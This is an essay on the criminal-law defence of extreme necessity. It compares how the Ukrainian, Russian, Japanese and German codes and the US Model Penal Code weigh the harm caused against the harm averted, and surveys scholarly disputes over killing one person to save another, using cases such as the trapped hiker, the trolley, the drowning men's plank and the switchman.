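# Extreme necessity in criminal law: disputes over which interest comes first, and leaving the choice to AI

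## What extreme necessity is and how an act is judged under it

Extreme necessity is a criminal-law defence for a person who harms one protected interest to save another from a danger that no other means could avert. A protected interest is anything the criminal law guards, such as life, health, liberty, property or public order. The name comes from Ukrainian and Russian law; lawyers in English-speaking countries speak of "necessity" or "choice of evils". Anyone who applies the defence has to decide whether the harm done or the harm averted was greater, and lawyers disagree most sharply when one person has taken a life to save another life. Stojanović (2022), in *Opravdanje i granice krajnje nužde* ("The justification and limits of extreme necessity"), lists some of the situations that raise this problem today: the choice of which Covid-19 patients to treat when a hospital cannot treat them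 all, the shooting down of a hijacked passenger plane, the torture of a terrorist who has planted a bomb, and the behaviour of a self-driving car.

### The hiker in the cabin

The usual easy case comes from *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life* (1977), by the American philosopher Joel Feinberg. An unexpected blizzard catches a backpacker in high mountain country. She finds a locked cabin, boarded up for the winter, smashes a window and climbs in. She waits three days for the storm to pass, eating the owner's food and burning his wooden furniture to keep warm. Feinberg thought her plainly justified. But she has broken into a building, destroyed property and taken someone else's food, and a lawyer has to work through several steps before calling any of this lawful.

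The defence requires a real danger to a protected interest. The source of the danger does not matter, so a blizzard that threatens the hiker's life is enough, as is a flood, an animal, an epidemic or an accident. If she only imagines the danger, the defence does not apply, and Stojanović would judge her under the ordinary rules on mistakes of fact. A student article on the Russian rules, Масленникова's (2023) *Крайняя необходимость как обстоятельство, исключающее преступность деяния* ("Extreme necessity as a circumstance excluding criminality of the act"), describes a case decided on this point. A driver named Vaduev had run over and killed two people. His lawyer argued that a group armed with shovels, stones and metal bars had been hitting the car. Witnesses testified that nobody had attacked it, and in 2019 Russia's Supreme Court rejected the defence because it found no evidence of danger.

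The danger must also be present, meaning it has begun or is about to begin and has not passed. A hiker who breaks in during September because she expects snow in December does not qualify. Stojanović also counts long-lasting dangers as present, such as a house that could collapse on any day, because the danger exists all along and only the date of the injury is uncertain. He is more reluctant to allow the defence for the general hazards of life. He thinks someone who takes a stranger's car to drive a badly injured person to hospital may have the defence, but someone who steals to pay for a life-saving operation does not, because illness and poverty are problems for society and the state to solve. He concedes that no precise criterion separates the two cases.

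Criminal codes differ on whether they exclude dangers that the person caused. Stojanović mentions a textbook example of a mountaineer who sets out despite a warning from someone who knows the area, then breaks into a hut to avoid freezing. He has no defence in Serbia, where the code excludes dangers that the person caused intentionally or negligently, although a court may reduce his sentence if he was only negligent. German law has no such exclusion, and neither does the text of the Ukrainian or Russian article.

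The act must also have been the only way to avert the danger. If the hiker could have walked down to the village, she should have done so. If she did have to break in, she should have done as little damage as she could, presumably by burning the firewood before the chairs. According to Stojanović, she need not risk a milder method that might fail, and a court should consider her options as they appeared to her in the storm, not only as they became clear afterwards. Масленникова quotes a 2019 review in which Russia's Supreme Court found that judges had difficulty deciding whether a danger was real and whether the person could have dealt with it without harming third parties.

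The person harmed is normally such a third party, like the cabin owner, who did not cause the blizzard. Russian doctrine, as Масленникова presents it, makes this a condition of the defence even when the danger comes from a human attack, so harm to the attacker falls under self-defence and harm to anyone else falls under necessity. Stojanović's account is a little looser. He cites two Belgrade courts that dealt with a man who broke down a neighbour's door to shut off a valve because water from her flat was pouring into his. Although the danger came from her flat, the courts treated the case as necessity because a leaking pipe is not an attack.

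The last step is to compare the harm caused with the harm averted. Losing a window, some food and some furniture is a much smaller harm than losing a human life, so the hiker easily passes this test.

If she had failed, the consequences would have depended on which requirement she had not met. If the danger had not been real, or if she had had another way out, she would have committed an ordinary crime. If the danger was real and unavoidable but she did more harm than the defence allows, lawyers call it excess of necessity. The Ukrainian code defines excess as wilfully causing more harm than was averted, according to the English text in *Necessity*, the University of Nottingham's collection of national provisions. Even then, a person is not liable if the danger agitated her so much that she could not weigh the two harms. The Russian article, which the University of Nottingham also reproduces,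 sets a lower limit and treats causing harm equal to the harm averted as excess.

A finding that the hiker committed no crime does not settle who pays for the furniture. Feinberg borrowed the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's distinction between infringing a right and violating it, which means infringing it wrongly. The hiker infringes the owner's property right without violating it, and on Feinberg's view she owes him compensation. Christie (2006) rejects this in *The Unwarranted Conclusions Drawn From Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co*. He holds that a person who destroys property to save a life owes nothing, but also that nobody may use or consume another's property over the owner's objections, which makes even the hiker's case slightly less clear. Under the Russian civil code, the person who caused the harm generally pays, but the court may shift the cost to whoever benefited from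 the rescue or waive some or all of it.

### Qualification, and where values come in

Lawyers in Ukraine and Russia call this legal classification of an act "qualification". It means deciding which rule the act falls under and whether it is a crime at all. Under Article 2 of Ukraine's *Criminal Code* (2013), a person is criminally liable only for a socially dangerous act that has the elements of a crime as the code defines them. Breaking a window to get into someone's cabin ordinarily has those elements, but not if it is done in extreme necessity. According to *Causing Harm Under Circumstances That Exclude the Criminal Illegality of the Act*, a Ukrainian article on these defences, the authorities must then end the prosecution because the elements of an offence are absent.

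Most of the steps in qualification concern facts, such as whether there was a storm or a village within reach. These can be hard to establish, and deciding how near a danger must be takes some judgement, but two lawyers who accept the same evidence will usually agree. Comparing the harms is different because the harm averted never happened, so the court has to estimate it. The court then needs a scale for comparing a life, a finger, a week of liberty and a cabin, and the evidence does not supply one.

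Suppose the cold threatened two of the hiker's fingers, and her only way of signalling for help was to burn down a cabin that was its owner's home. Two lawyers could agree on every fact and still classify the act differently, one as lawful because bodily integrity comes first, the other as excess because the loss of a home outweighs two fingers. Neither the Ukrainian nor the Russian article contains such a ranking of interests. Both refer to larger or equal harm but don't define what makes it larger or equal. Масленникова reports that, as a rule, damage to property counts for less than damage to health, which is enough to decide the original cabin case but helps little when the property destroyed is someone's home and the threatened injury is the loss of two fingers.

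### The difference from self-defence

Self-defence also allows a person to cause harm to avert harm, but its rules are more generous because the harm falls on the attacker. Article 36 of the Ukrainian code, in the University of Nottingham text, gives a person the right to defend herself even if she could have avoided the attack or called for help. The hiker, by contrast, loses the necessity defence if she had another way out. A Ukrainian defender may also use weapons against an armed attacker, a group, or someone forcing his way into a home, however serious the injury. There is no comparable rule for necessity, where the size of the harm decides the case.

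The reason is that the loss falls on different people. An attacker has made himself a party to the conflict by acting unlawfully, while the cabin owner has done nothing and often is not even there. Lawyers traditionally describe self-defence as right against wrong and necessity as right against right, and Stojanović thinks necessity is much harder to justify. He discusses two attempts to justify it. The first is that the law favours the weightier interest. The second is that people who live together owe each other limited solidarity, so each must accept a small loss to spare another a large one. He thinks the two complement each other but that neither is a complete answer. He also concludes that a defender who misjudges how much force she needs shares the risk of that mistake with her attacker, whereas someone who acts in necessity bears the risk alone.

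An attack can produce both situations at once. If a man being chased smashes a bystander's shop window to escape, his act against the bystander is one of necessity. Stojanović would deny him that defence if he could have stopped the attack by hurting the attacker instead.

### Justification and excuse

Once the hiker has passed every step, her act can be described as either justified or excused. A justification makes the act lawful, while an excuse leaves it unlawful but frees her from blame because nobody could fairly have expected her to do otherwise.

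The encyclopedia entry *Justification* takes the first view of a hiker who shelters from a storm in an empty house. She chose the lesser evil, and the word "necessity" is misleading if it suggests that she had no free will. Canadian law takes the second view. In *Perka v The Queen* (1984), the court treated necessity as an excuse for an act that remains wrong, available where the person realistically had no other choice. A later Nova Scotia judgment, in a case where the accused had driven a companion with a gashed head to hospital while impaired, quotes *Perka*'s reasoning that it is inappropriate to punish actions that are "normatively 'involuntary'". The excuse also covers break-ins. Pique Newsmagazine's *Caught in the act yet not guilty* reports that a Canadian judge acquitted Jim Nelson, a homeless man who broke into a building in Whistler in December 2002 during a 60-day fast and said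 he had feared for his life.

Justification and excuse both lead to acquittal for the person on trial, but the difference matters to everyone else involved. Suppose the owner arrives during the blizzard and tries to throw the hiker out. If she has a justification, she is acting lawfully, so he has no right of self-defence against her. If she has only an excuse, he does. Stojanović cites Austria, which recognises both kinds of necessity, as a country that makes this distinction. The difference also matters to a friend who lifts her through the window. A justification applies to the act itself, so the friend has helped with something lawful. An excuse applies to the person who was in danger, and Stojanović notes that it does not protect those who urged her on or helped her.

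Serbian law treats extreme necessity only as a justification, and the justification applies even when the harm caused is as great as the harm averted. Stojanović recognises that the code can therefore be read as permitting a person to kill to save his own life. The victim would then have no right of self-defence, because the act would be lawful. Stojanović argues that the victim is also in extreme necessity and may fight back on that ground. The cabin owner could not use this argument, because risking a life to save his furniture would be excess.

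### The plank and the trolley

A collision of lives is a situation in which one person's life can be saved only by taking another's. Two imaginary cases have become the standard examples. In the older one, the plank of Carneades, two shipwrecked men reach for a plank that can carry only one, and one kills the other to get it. The example first appears in Cicero, and the Christian writer Lactantius later attributed it to a lecture that the Greek philosopher Carneades gave in Rome in 155 BC. Kant took a position close to what lawyers now call an excuse. He thought that such a killing was still wrong, but that there was no point in punishing it because no threat of punishment could deter a man about to drown.

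The philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the other case in 1967, and Thomson developed it at length. A runaway trolley is heading for five men, and a passer-by can throw a switch that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. Christie treats this case and Feinberg's cabin as the two basic models in the modern discussion of necessity.

The cases differ in who was in danger to begin with. Both men in the water were going to drown unless one of them got the plank. The man on the side track was an uninvolved person, safe until the passer-by threw the switch. The passer-by also kills one person to save five others, while the man who seizes the plank kills one person to save himself. Scholars disagree about whether any of these facts can make the killing lawful, only excusable, or neither.

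### What can count as evidence of a ranking

A statute shows what a legislature declared. It can settle cases where the harm caused equals the harm averted, as the Russian article does, without ranking the interests involved. Scholarly writing shows which rankings lawyers are prepared to argue for, often in cases no court has seen.

A ruling shows how a court weighed harms in a real case only if the court got as far as comparing them. In Vaduev's case, two people died and the defence failed, but the ruling doesn't show how Russian judges weigh lives because the court stopped at the question of danger. Rulings are also scarce. According to Supreme Court figures cited by Масленникова, Russian courts acquitted three people under the necessity article between 2009 and 2012.

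Surveys and experiments make up for the scarcity, since a researcher can present the same choice between lives to thousands of people and vary one detail at a time. They record what people say, or choose on a screen, when no one is in danger. Official rules for automated vehicles show what a regulator was willing to fix in advance, but not what the vehicles then do on the road. A tester can observe how an AI system answers the cases it is given, and whether its answers stay the same when the wording changes.

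## How criminal codes compare the harm done with the harm averted

A legislature can let courts decide the value of each interest and still control the comparison by fixing how much greater the harm averted must be. The codes of Ukraine, Japan, Russia and Germany and the American Model Penal Code all do this, but they set different thresholds. The differences are easiest to see as inequalities, where C is the harm caused and A is the harm averted.

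### Codes that allow equal harm

Under Article 39 of the Ukrainian code, a person exceeds the limits of extreme necessity, and so commits a crime, by wilfully causing harm "larger than the harm thus prevented", in the University of Nottingham's English text. If the other requirements of necessity are met, causing equal or lesser harm is not a crime. Someone who causes greater harm through carelessness has not exceeded the limits either. Parliament amended the article in 2018 to fit new terminology but did not change the comparison. Article 40 applies the same rule to coercion, so a court would also use it to judge a man who harmed a stranger because someone was holding a gun to his head.

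Some Ukrainian lawyers describe the rule differently. Koval (2024), in *Крайня необхідність: фізичний та психологічний примус* ("Extreme necessity: physical and psychological coercion"), writes that the harm caused must be smaller than the harm averted, which would make causing equal harm a crime. The wording of Article 39 does not support her reading, although some scholars argue on constitutional grounds against applying that wording to killings.

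Article 42 suggests that the drafters could have made an exception for life if they had wanted one. It protects people who cause harm while taking a justified risk for a socially useful purpose, but not if they knowingly endangered other people's lives. Article 39 contains no such limit. The two situations differ, though, because a person who takes a risk for a useful purpose can usually decide not to, while a person in danger has to act or suffer the harm. A working group has been drafting a new Ukrainian criminal code since 2019, but Article 39 remains in force until parliament replaces it.

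Japan's Penal Code has nearly the same inequality. Under Article 37, an act that averts a present danger to life, body, liberty or property escapes punishment only if the harm it produces "does not exceed the harm to be averted" (C ≤ A), in the University of Nottingham's translation. If the harm was excessive, a court may still reduce the punishment or exculpate the offender. People under a special professional obligation, presumably including firefighters, cannot use the defence. Because the article provides only that the act is not punishable, Japanese scholars disagree about whether the defence is a justification, an excuse or both.

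### Codes that require the harm averted to be greater

The Russian article has the same number as the Ukrainian one and much the same structure, but it treats equal harm differently. In the University of Nottingham's translation, a person exceeds the limits of necessity by causing "equal or more considerable harm", so the act is lawful only if it causes less harm than it averts, and is otherwise a crime.

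Unlike the Ukrainian article, the Russian one also includes the condition that the harm obviously does not correspond to the nature and degree of the danger and to the circumstances in which the person averted it. Oreshkina (2017) holds in *Глава Уголовного кодекса РФ об обстоятельствах, исключающих преступность деяния* ("The chapter of the Russian Criminal Code on circumstances excluding the criminality of an act") that causing equal harm is simply unlawful. A defence lawyer might argue from the condition that equal harm counts as excess only when it is also obviously out of proportion. Oreshkina considers the condition redundant, because a harm smaller than the one averted always corresponds to the danger, and would delete it.

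The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and scholars, published the Model Penal Code in 1962 as a template for state legislatures. The Code is not in force anywhere. Section 3.02 justifies conduct that a person believes necessary to avoid a harm or evil, provided that this evil is "greater than that sought to be prevented by the law defining the offense charged" (A > C). Equal harms therefore do not justify the conduct, as under the Russian rule.

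The American section differs from the Russian article in two other ways. A person only has to believe that the act was necessary, but the requirement that the evil avoided be greater does not mention belief, so someone who breaks a stranger's leg to save his dog is not justified by a sincere belief that the dog is worth more. Unusually, people who recklessly or negligently created the danger lose the justification only if they are charged with an offense for which recklessness or negligence is enough.

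### Germany's two rules

German law has separate provisions for justification and excuse. Section 34 of the Criminal Code, which covers justification, makes an act lawful only if "the protected interest substantially outweighs the one interfered with" (in a recent translation). A small surplus is not enough, so the condition can be written A ≫ C. The act must also be an adequate means of averting the danger, so a court can refuse the defence even when the comparison favours the defendant.

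Section 35 excuses a person who commits an unlawful act to avert a present danger to life, limb or liberty from himself, a relative or someone close to him, without requiring any comparison of harms. It may therefore excuse a man who kills to save his sister, but it does not excuse one who kills to save five strangers. The excuse fails if the person could have been expected to accept the danger, in particular because he caused it or had a special legal duty to face it. Section 34 does not expressly exclude people who caused the danger, so the cause of the danger matters more under the German excuse than under the German justification.

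### What the inequalities leave undefined

All these inequalities except the one in section 34 set an exact threshold where C equals A, but a court needs values for C and A to apply them, and the codes provide no unit of measurement. Section 34 requires the court to consider the legal interests affected and the degree of danger, but assigns no value to either. The Model Penal Code comes closest to providing a method because it ties one side of the comparison to the purpose of the broken law. In a burglary trial, for example, the court could at least start with the purpose of the burglary law.

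The obvious unit for comparing killings is a life, but the wording of the codes doesn't exclude others. A lawyer could count the years each person had left to live. By that measure, killing a man of eighty to save a child would avert far more harm than it caused. German lawyers reject this and hold that every life has the same rank, regardless of age or health. They bring this principle to section 34, whose text doesn't specify how to compare two lives.

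The codes also do not settle whether the number of lives lost affects the amount of harm. A court might hold that two deaths are twice the harm of one, or that the loss of a life is the greatest possible harm, so a second death does not increase it. Both positions treat everyone as equal. The Institute's commentary on the Model Penal Code supports counting lives. In its example, a man breaches a dike because it is the only way to save a town, knowing that the water will drown the people in a farmhouse. The commentary considers this justified because it saves more innocent lives than it takes.

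Probability complicates the comparison even where the unit is clear. Suppose that a driver and his child would each die with probability p if he stayed on course, while swerving would certainly kill a pedestrian. The expected number of deaths is 2p if he stays on course and 1 if he swerves. At p = 0.3, a Ukrainian court that multiplied each harm by its probability would compare 0.6 deaths averted with 1 caused and find excess. A court that counted both threatened deaths in full would compare 2 with 1 and acquit him. At p = 0.5, the expected deaths are equal, and the driver would have the defence in Ukraine but not in Russia.

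Of the five texts, only the German and Russian ones mention the degree of danger in the comparison, and the Russian phrase is part of the condition that Oreshkina would delete. None of the five requires multiplying harm by probability.

A related difficulty is that both the Ukrainian and the Russian article refer to harm that the person "averted", as though the rescue had worked. Oreshkina gives the example of someone who takes a stranger's car without permission to drive a seriously ill man to hospital, where the doctors fail to save him. On a literal reading, the driver averted no harm, so any harm he caused was greater. Oreshkina thinks he still acted in extreme necessity, and she proposes changing the Russian participle so that it refers to the harm a person was trying to avert. The Japanese wording, "to be averted", avoids the problem, and so does the Model Penal Code, which refers to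 the harm the person sought to avoid.

### Four drivers under each rule

The choice of tense and the treatment of equal harms decide cases in which someone dies. The table applies each rule to four versions of a case in which a driver's brakes have failed and he can survive only by steering into pedestrians who were in no danger until then. In each version, he did not cause the failure, no other manoeuvre was possible, everyone he saves would certainly have died, and he knows he will kill the people he hits. "No answer" means that the result depends on whether lives can be added together.

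| Rule | Saves himself and his child, kills one | Saves himself, kills one | Saves himself, kills two | Saves himself and his child, kills three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, Article 39: excess if C > A | No crime | No crime | No answer | No answer |
| Japan, Article 37: not punishable if C ≤ A | Not punishable | Not punishable | No answer | No answer |
| Russia, Article 39: excess if C ≥ A | No answer | Excess | Excess | Excess |
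| Model Penal Code, section 3.02: justified if A > C | No answer | Not justified | Not justified | Not justified |
| Germany, section 34: lawful if A ≫ C | No answer | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Germany, section 35: no comparison | Excused | Excused | Excused | Excused |

When a driver kills one person to save only himself, each code gives a definite result, because there is one life on each side and no need to add lives together. In Ukraine he commits no crime, because causing harm equal to the harm averted is not treated as excess. In Russia it is, so he commits a crime. In Germany he acts unlawfully but goes unpunished.

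Refusing to add up lives has opposite effects in Russia and Ukraine, because harm equal to the harm averted counts as excess in Russia but not in Ukraine. A Russian judge who believes that one life weighs as much as any number of lives would have to convict a driver who killed one person to save himself and his child. A Ukrainian judge with the same belief would acquit a driver who killed two people, or twenty, to save himself. In German law, the refusal to count lives protects people from being sacrificed for a larger group. If a Ukrainian judge read it into Article 39, it would remove the limit on how many people someone may kill to save a life.

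A judge could also hold that lives cannot be weighed against each other, so that C is neither greater than A, nor equal to it, nor smaller. Read literally, the Ukrainian and Russian articles would then acquit the driver in every case, since the prosecution could never show excess. The Japanese article would do the same, because the harm caused would never exceed the harm to be averted. The Model Penal Code and section 34 would not justify his act, since both require the interest he saved to be the weightier one. The codes therefore also differ in which side benefits when the harms cannot be compared, although no court is likely to acquit on that ground alone.

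The Ukrainian criminal lawyer Radutniy compares harms by counting lives. In *Мораль і право для штучного інтелекту та цифрової людини* ("Morality and law for artificial intelligence and the digital human"), he applies Article 39 to three of the four drivers. He thinks the driver who saves himself and his child by killing one pedestrian acts entirely within the law. This result doesn't depend on the count, since the driver would also go free if two lives weighed the same as one. The count does decide Radutniy's second case, in which the driver who saves only himself by killing two people is liable for excess of necessity, though the circumstances mitigate his sentence.

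In Radutniy's case of three deaths, a father kills three homeless people, who lead what Radutniy calls an immoral life, to save himself and a small child. Radutniy suspects that moral opinion would waver somewhat over the killing, but he finds nothing in the victims' way of life that justifies it. His result therefore depends on the number of victims but not on their social standing. Article 39 has no rule on either point, so he has to choose for himself how to measure harm.

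A driver whose act is marked "excess" in the table would not always go to prison. In Ukraine, the exemption for people too agitated to weigh the harms might well cover a driver with a second or two to decide. A Japanese court can exculpate a driver who caused too much harm. The German excuse is worded the most generously of the three, because it sets no upper limit on the number of victims. A court that wanted to set a limit would have to base it on the clause about dangers that a person could have been expected to accept.

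None of the rules explicitly gives the pedestrians extra protection for having been safe to begin with. A lawyer who thinks it matters that they were uninvolved has to argue that this affects the value of their interests or, in Germany, whether the means were adequate.

### Rankings inferred from chapters and penalties

When the two interests differ in kind, lawyers can look for a ranking elsewhere in the code. The Ukrainian and Russian codes each have a General Part, which contains the rules that apply to all crimes, including the rule on necessity. Each also has a Special Part, which defines individual crimes and groups them into chapters by the interest harmed. Some scholars treat the order of those chapters as an order of importance. They also compare penalties, reasoning that a legislature punishes most severely the losses it most wants to prevent. If they are right, a court could decide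 whether someone's home outweighs a stranger's two fingers by comparing the sentences for arson and for injury.

Kochoi (2023) applies both methods to the Russian criminal code in *Жизнь человека как приоритетный объект уголовно-правовой охраны* ("Human life as a priority object of protection under criminal law"). He notes that the code, unlike Russia's Land Code, has no express principle giving priority to human life and health, so the ranking has to be inferred.

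The history gives the method some support. Crimes against life were in the fifth chapter of the Russian code of 1922, the sixth chapter of the 1926 code, and the third chapter of the 1960 code, behind crimes against the state and crimes against socialist property. Penalties followed a similar pattern. Under the 1926 code a murderer faced at most ten years, while courts could have people shot for counter-revolutionary crimes. In 1962 the legislature made very large thefts of state property punishable by death or the same prison terms as aggravated murder, and added confiscation of property. These provisions strongly suggest that the Soviet legislature valued the state and its property very highly.

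The present code, in force since January 1997, put crimes against life in the first chapter of the Special Part. Aggravated murder carried eight years to life in prison, or death, and the General Part reserved the two heaviest penalties for especially grave crimes against life. Kochoi concludes that the code then ranked life highest.

Kochoi argues that later amendments put this in doubt. In 2004 the legislature extended life imprisonment to especially grave crimes against public security and raised the minimum term for the gravest terrorist offence to fifteen years. In 2012 it extended life imprisonment to the gravest sexual offences against children under fourteen and the most serious drug offences, also with a fifteen-year minimum. An article on international terrorism, added in 2016, allows eight to twenty years for what amounts to aiding an act that may not involve killing. In 2022 the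 legislature extended life imprisonment to sexual crimes against minors of any age. The minimum for aggravated murder is still eight years, so in Kochoi's view several crimes that do not target life carry heavier penalties than murder, and some carry heavier penalties than even genocide.

Kochoi also objects to how the law treats killings that form part of a larger crime. Since 2008 a terrorist act in which the terrorist intentionally kills someone has been a single offence, with no separate conviction for murder. Leaving life imprisonment aside, the maximum sentence is twenty years, whereas convictions for both crimes could bring thirty. Kochoi thinks this makes life a secondary interest and protects it less, contrary to what the legislature intended. He would require separate convictions and allow no crime to carry a heavier penalty than murder.

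Kochoi's evidence shows that the penalties changed, but it is less clear whether the ranking of interests changed with them, because his result depends on which penalty he compares. In practice, murder and the gravest terrorist, sexual and drug offences now share a maximum of life imprisonment, and murder ranks lower because its minimum terms are shorter. The code also still provides for the death penalty for aggravated murder but not for those other offences. Kochoi leaves this out because Russian courts stopped imposing death sentences soon after the code came into force, so the legislature had no reason to extend the penalty to other offences. That is sensible for comparing how severely courts can punish, but a provision that courts no longer use may still be evidence of what the legislature thought most serious when it wrote the code.

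Penalties also reflect things other than the value of the interest. A legislature may set a high minimum because a crime threatens many people at once, because offenders are hard to catch, or because the public is angry. In Kochoi's own material, the minimum sentence for killing a judge or a police officer because of their work was twelve years from the beginning, against eight for other aggravated murders. If minimum sentences measured the worth of the interest, a judge's life would have ranked above a teacher's even when, on his account, life came first in the code. A more natural explanation is that such a killing also attacks the justice system.

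The method is harder to apply to the Ukrainian code, where the indicators conflict. In the English text on the Cyber Policy Portal, Article 1 lists human rights and liberties before property and public order among the things the code protects. But the Special Part opens with crimes against national security, followed by crimes against life. The limitation periods also favour the state. Ukrainian law sets no time limit on liability for crimes against national security, while a murderer may escape liability after fifteen years. Lawyers could therefore disagree about whether the individual or the state comes first, depending on which indicator they rely on.

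Even a reliable ranking of chapters would not help with the four drivers, because the lives they save and the lives they take fall under the same chapter. The closest guidance is the rule that makes killing two or more people aggravated murder in Russia. Kochoi thinks the rule does not go far enough, since it puts a double killing in the same category as a single killing with some other aggravating feature. Still, Russian law treats two deaths as worse than one when it punishes a murderer. A defence lawyer could therefore argue that the driver who kills one pedestrian to save himself and his child has caused less harm than he averted. The prosecutor could reply that a longer sentence for a second murder reflects a second wrong by the same person, and does not imply that saving two lives justifies killing one person.

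## Why legal scholars disagree about killing one person to save another

If a Ukrainian court reads Article 39 literally, a driver who kills one pedestrian to save only himself commits no crime. Some Ukrainian scholars accept this result, some think the constitution forbids it, and some agree that it is the law but want parliament to change it. Serbian, Russian, Czech and German lawyers work with different codes but use many of the same arguments.

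### The literal reading

In the encyclopedia entry *Крайня необхідність* ("Extreme necessity"), Baulin concludes that killing one person to save another is not a crime if the act meets every other condition of necessity, because the harm caused is allowed to equal the harm averted. Radutniy applies the same rule to drivers in *Дії штучного інтелекту у стані крайньої необхідності (ст.39 КК України)* ("Actions of artificial intelligence in a state of extreme necessity"), and adds that a driver's responsibility for his passengers should also count.

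Baulin held this view before the present code existed. In 1991 he argued that people who call such a rescue absurd ignore the human drive to save oneself, one's children and others close to one, according to Shvets's student paper from Odesa, *Питання допустимості позбавлення життя людини у стані крайньої необхідності* ("The permissibility of taking a human life in a state of extreme necessity"). However, the victim has the same drive. This drive may explain why a court shouldn't punish the man who takes the plank, but it isn't a reason to call his act lawful and the other man's death acceptable.

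Baulin's method also doesn't fully support his conclusion. He wants courts to compare harms by qualitative criteria, such as society's prevailing hierarchy of values and public morality. If most Ukrainians thought that killing a bystander was worse than dying in an accident, a court using these criteria could find that the driver had caused the greater harm. His conclusion therefore depends on society regarding the two deaths as equal.

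Another Ukrainian lawyer, Stetsiuk, quoted by Kuchuk (2016) in *Крайня необхідність у світлі європейських цінностей* ("Extreme necessity in the light of European values"), warns that the literal reading could lead to mass killing in medicine, including forced organ donation, the killing of newborns for stem cells and dangerous experiments on people who have not consented. The legal point is a good one, although the warning sounds exaggerated. Suppose a man with days to live kills a stranger who has the only matching liver. The danger is present, he has no other way to survive, and one person dies instead of another. Stojanović could refuse him the defence because he regards illness as a problem for society to solve, but Baulin can't easily do so because he lists illness and hunger among the possible sources of danger.

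### The constitutional objection

Article 27 of Ukraine's constitution provides that nobody may be arbitrarily deprived of life. Shvets thinks the literal reading of Article 39 contradicts it.

Much depends on the meaning of "arbitrarily", and the word alone does not settle the dispute. The constitution can hardly forbid every intentional killing, since Ukrainian law allows killing in self-defence. A supporter of the literal reading could say that a killing is not arbitrary if it meets a statute's strict conditions. An opponent could answer that it is arbitrary from the point of view of the victim, who did nothing to bring it about and died only because he was nearer or weaker.

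This constitutional argument against the necessity defence is harder to make in Czech law. Article 6 of the Czech Charter of Fundamental Rights and Freedoms protects life, but a killing does not breach the article if the law does not make the act punishable, as Zaoralová explains in *Taking Human Lives in Extreme Situations of Terrorist Attacks*.

Kuchuk argues more broadly that nobody can add lives together and compare the totals. Article 3 of the Ukrainian constitution declares the human being, with his or her life, health, honour and dignity, to be the highest social value, and Kuchuk takes this to refer to each individual. He also relies on the death penalty judgment of Ukraine's Constitutional Court, in which the court held that the right to life is inseparable from the right to dignity and that neither can be limited or abolished.

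His European material also concerns the death penalty. The European Convention on Human Rights allowed executions in 1950, a 1983 protocol restricted them to war or its imminent threat, and a 2002 protocol abolished them entirely. In *Soering v United Kingdom* (1989), the European Court of Human Rights considered the extradition of a man from England to Virginia, where he faced a murder charge. Judge De Meyer wrote separately that the Convention's permission for executions no longer reflected the state of European civilisation.

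These sources show that European states came to value even a murderer's life too highly to take it as a punishment. They are less relevant to necessity, because nobody else will die if the state spares a prisoner. When one person can be saved only by killing another, both have a right to life, and someone also dies if the law forbids the rescue. Kuchuk therefore needs another reason to put the prohibition on killing ahead of the rescue. He comes close to giving one when he writes that a person may choose to die for others but nobody else may make that choice for him.

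Kuchuk blames the whole disagreement on bad interpretation. He thinks scholars who read Article 39 literally ignore the constitution and the general principles of law. He compares them to Judge Gray in an American inheritance case, who would have let a man named Elmer inherit from the person he had killed because the statute had no exception for murderers. Kuchuk agrees with Judge Earl, who thought the legislature could not have intended anything so absurd.

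One weakness of the comparison is that Elmer stood to lose an inheritance, whereas a driver could go to prison because a court had added an unwritten exception to a defence. Criminal courts have good reason to be more cautious about unwritten exceptions, since people should be able to learn from the code what counts as a crime.

Lisova, whose dissertation Kuchuk and Shvets both discuss, avoids this difficulty. She thinks that killing one person to save another is immoral but lawful under the current Article 39, so she proposes amending it. For most interests, she would keep the present rule, under which there is excess only if the harm caused is greater than the harm averted. But if someone intentionally causes death or serious injury, she would also treat equal harm as excess. Her amendment would make the driver who kills one person to save himself liable. It would not settle the case of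 a driver who kills one person to save two, because Article 39 would still have no rule on whether two deaths are a greater harm than one.

### Whether numbers decide

In 1962 the Soviet lawyer Pashe-Ozersky rejected killing another person to save oneself but accepted killing one person to save several or many. The Soviet codes of the time required the harm caused to be smaller than the harm averted, which already ruled out killing one person to save one other. To allow killing one to save several, he only had to treat several deaths as a greater harm than one.

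Modern Russian doctrine is similar. Khmelevskaya (2020), in *Проблема коллизии жизней с позиций философской рефлексии* ("The collision of lives in philosophical perspective"), quotes a textbook that allows killing in extreme necessity only in exceptional cases, when nothing else can prevent the deaths of several people. She observes that this rule in effect compares numbers of lives, even though lawyers also say every life has absolute value.

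Treating each person as equally important is compatible with saving the greater number. If someone can save either one stranger or five, they have a reason to save the five, because otherwise four of them would make no difference to the decision. It is harder to determine whether this reason is strong enough to justify killing one person to save five.

Kuchuk thinks killing one person to save others is never acceptable, even if millions of lives are at stake. He asks readers to imagine themselves as the person who would be killed. But they can also imagine themselves as each of the people who would be saved, so the exercise doesn't favour either side. He then asks them to imagine that the person who would be killed is their mother, and reports that in a survey he has run for about eight years, very few people would kill her to save two or three strangers. He infers that sacrificing a stranger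 instead would be a double standard.

That inference is doubtful. People who would refuse to kill their mother to save three strangers may also be willing to kill a stranger to save her, which Kuchuk would condemn. Their answers show how much they love their mothers, and a legislature cannot use that to measure what strangers owe each other. The argument does fit the German excuse in section 35, which allows for such attachments.

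### The switchman

German lawyers usually discuss whether the number of lives matters through an example that Hans Welzel published in 1951, sixteen years before Foot's trolley problem. A freight train is heading for a full passenger train stopped on the same track. A switchman notices and diverts the freight train onto a siding, where it kills a group of track workers. Far more people would have died in the passenger train.

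Most German scholars consider it unlawful for someone to divert a train into people to save others. Section 34 of the German Criminal Code would justify diverting the train into a flock of sheep, but not into people. Section 35 does not excuse the person who diverts it unless he or someone close to him was in danger.

German lawyers give several reasons for denying that killing one person to save others is justified, and they are not equally strong. One is that all lives rank equally and cannot be added together. No single person suffers five deaths, so on this view five deaths are not a larger loss than the death of one worker. This argument is enough to deny a justification under section 34, but it does not show that diverting the train is worse than letting it run on.

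Another reason is that killing is more serious than failing to rescue, so the prohibition on killing comes before any duty to save the passengers. German lawyers also point out that the workers were safe on the siding, while the passengers had only a chance of rescue. Someone could accept both points and still count lives, for example by requiring more than five lives saved to justify actively killing one uninvolved person. These arguments therefore support a high threshold at least as well as an absolute prohibition.

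Stojanović is also sceptical of the claim that lives cannot be weighed against each other. He finds it attractive but sees it as more a moral claim than a legal one, and he doubts that it could be used to refute a Serbian judgment applying the necessity article to someone who had killed one person to save several. He adds that German law recognises some exceptions, which are hard to defend if lives can never be compared.

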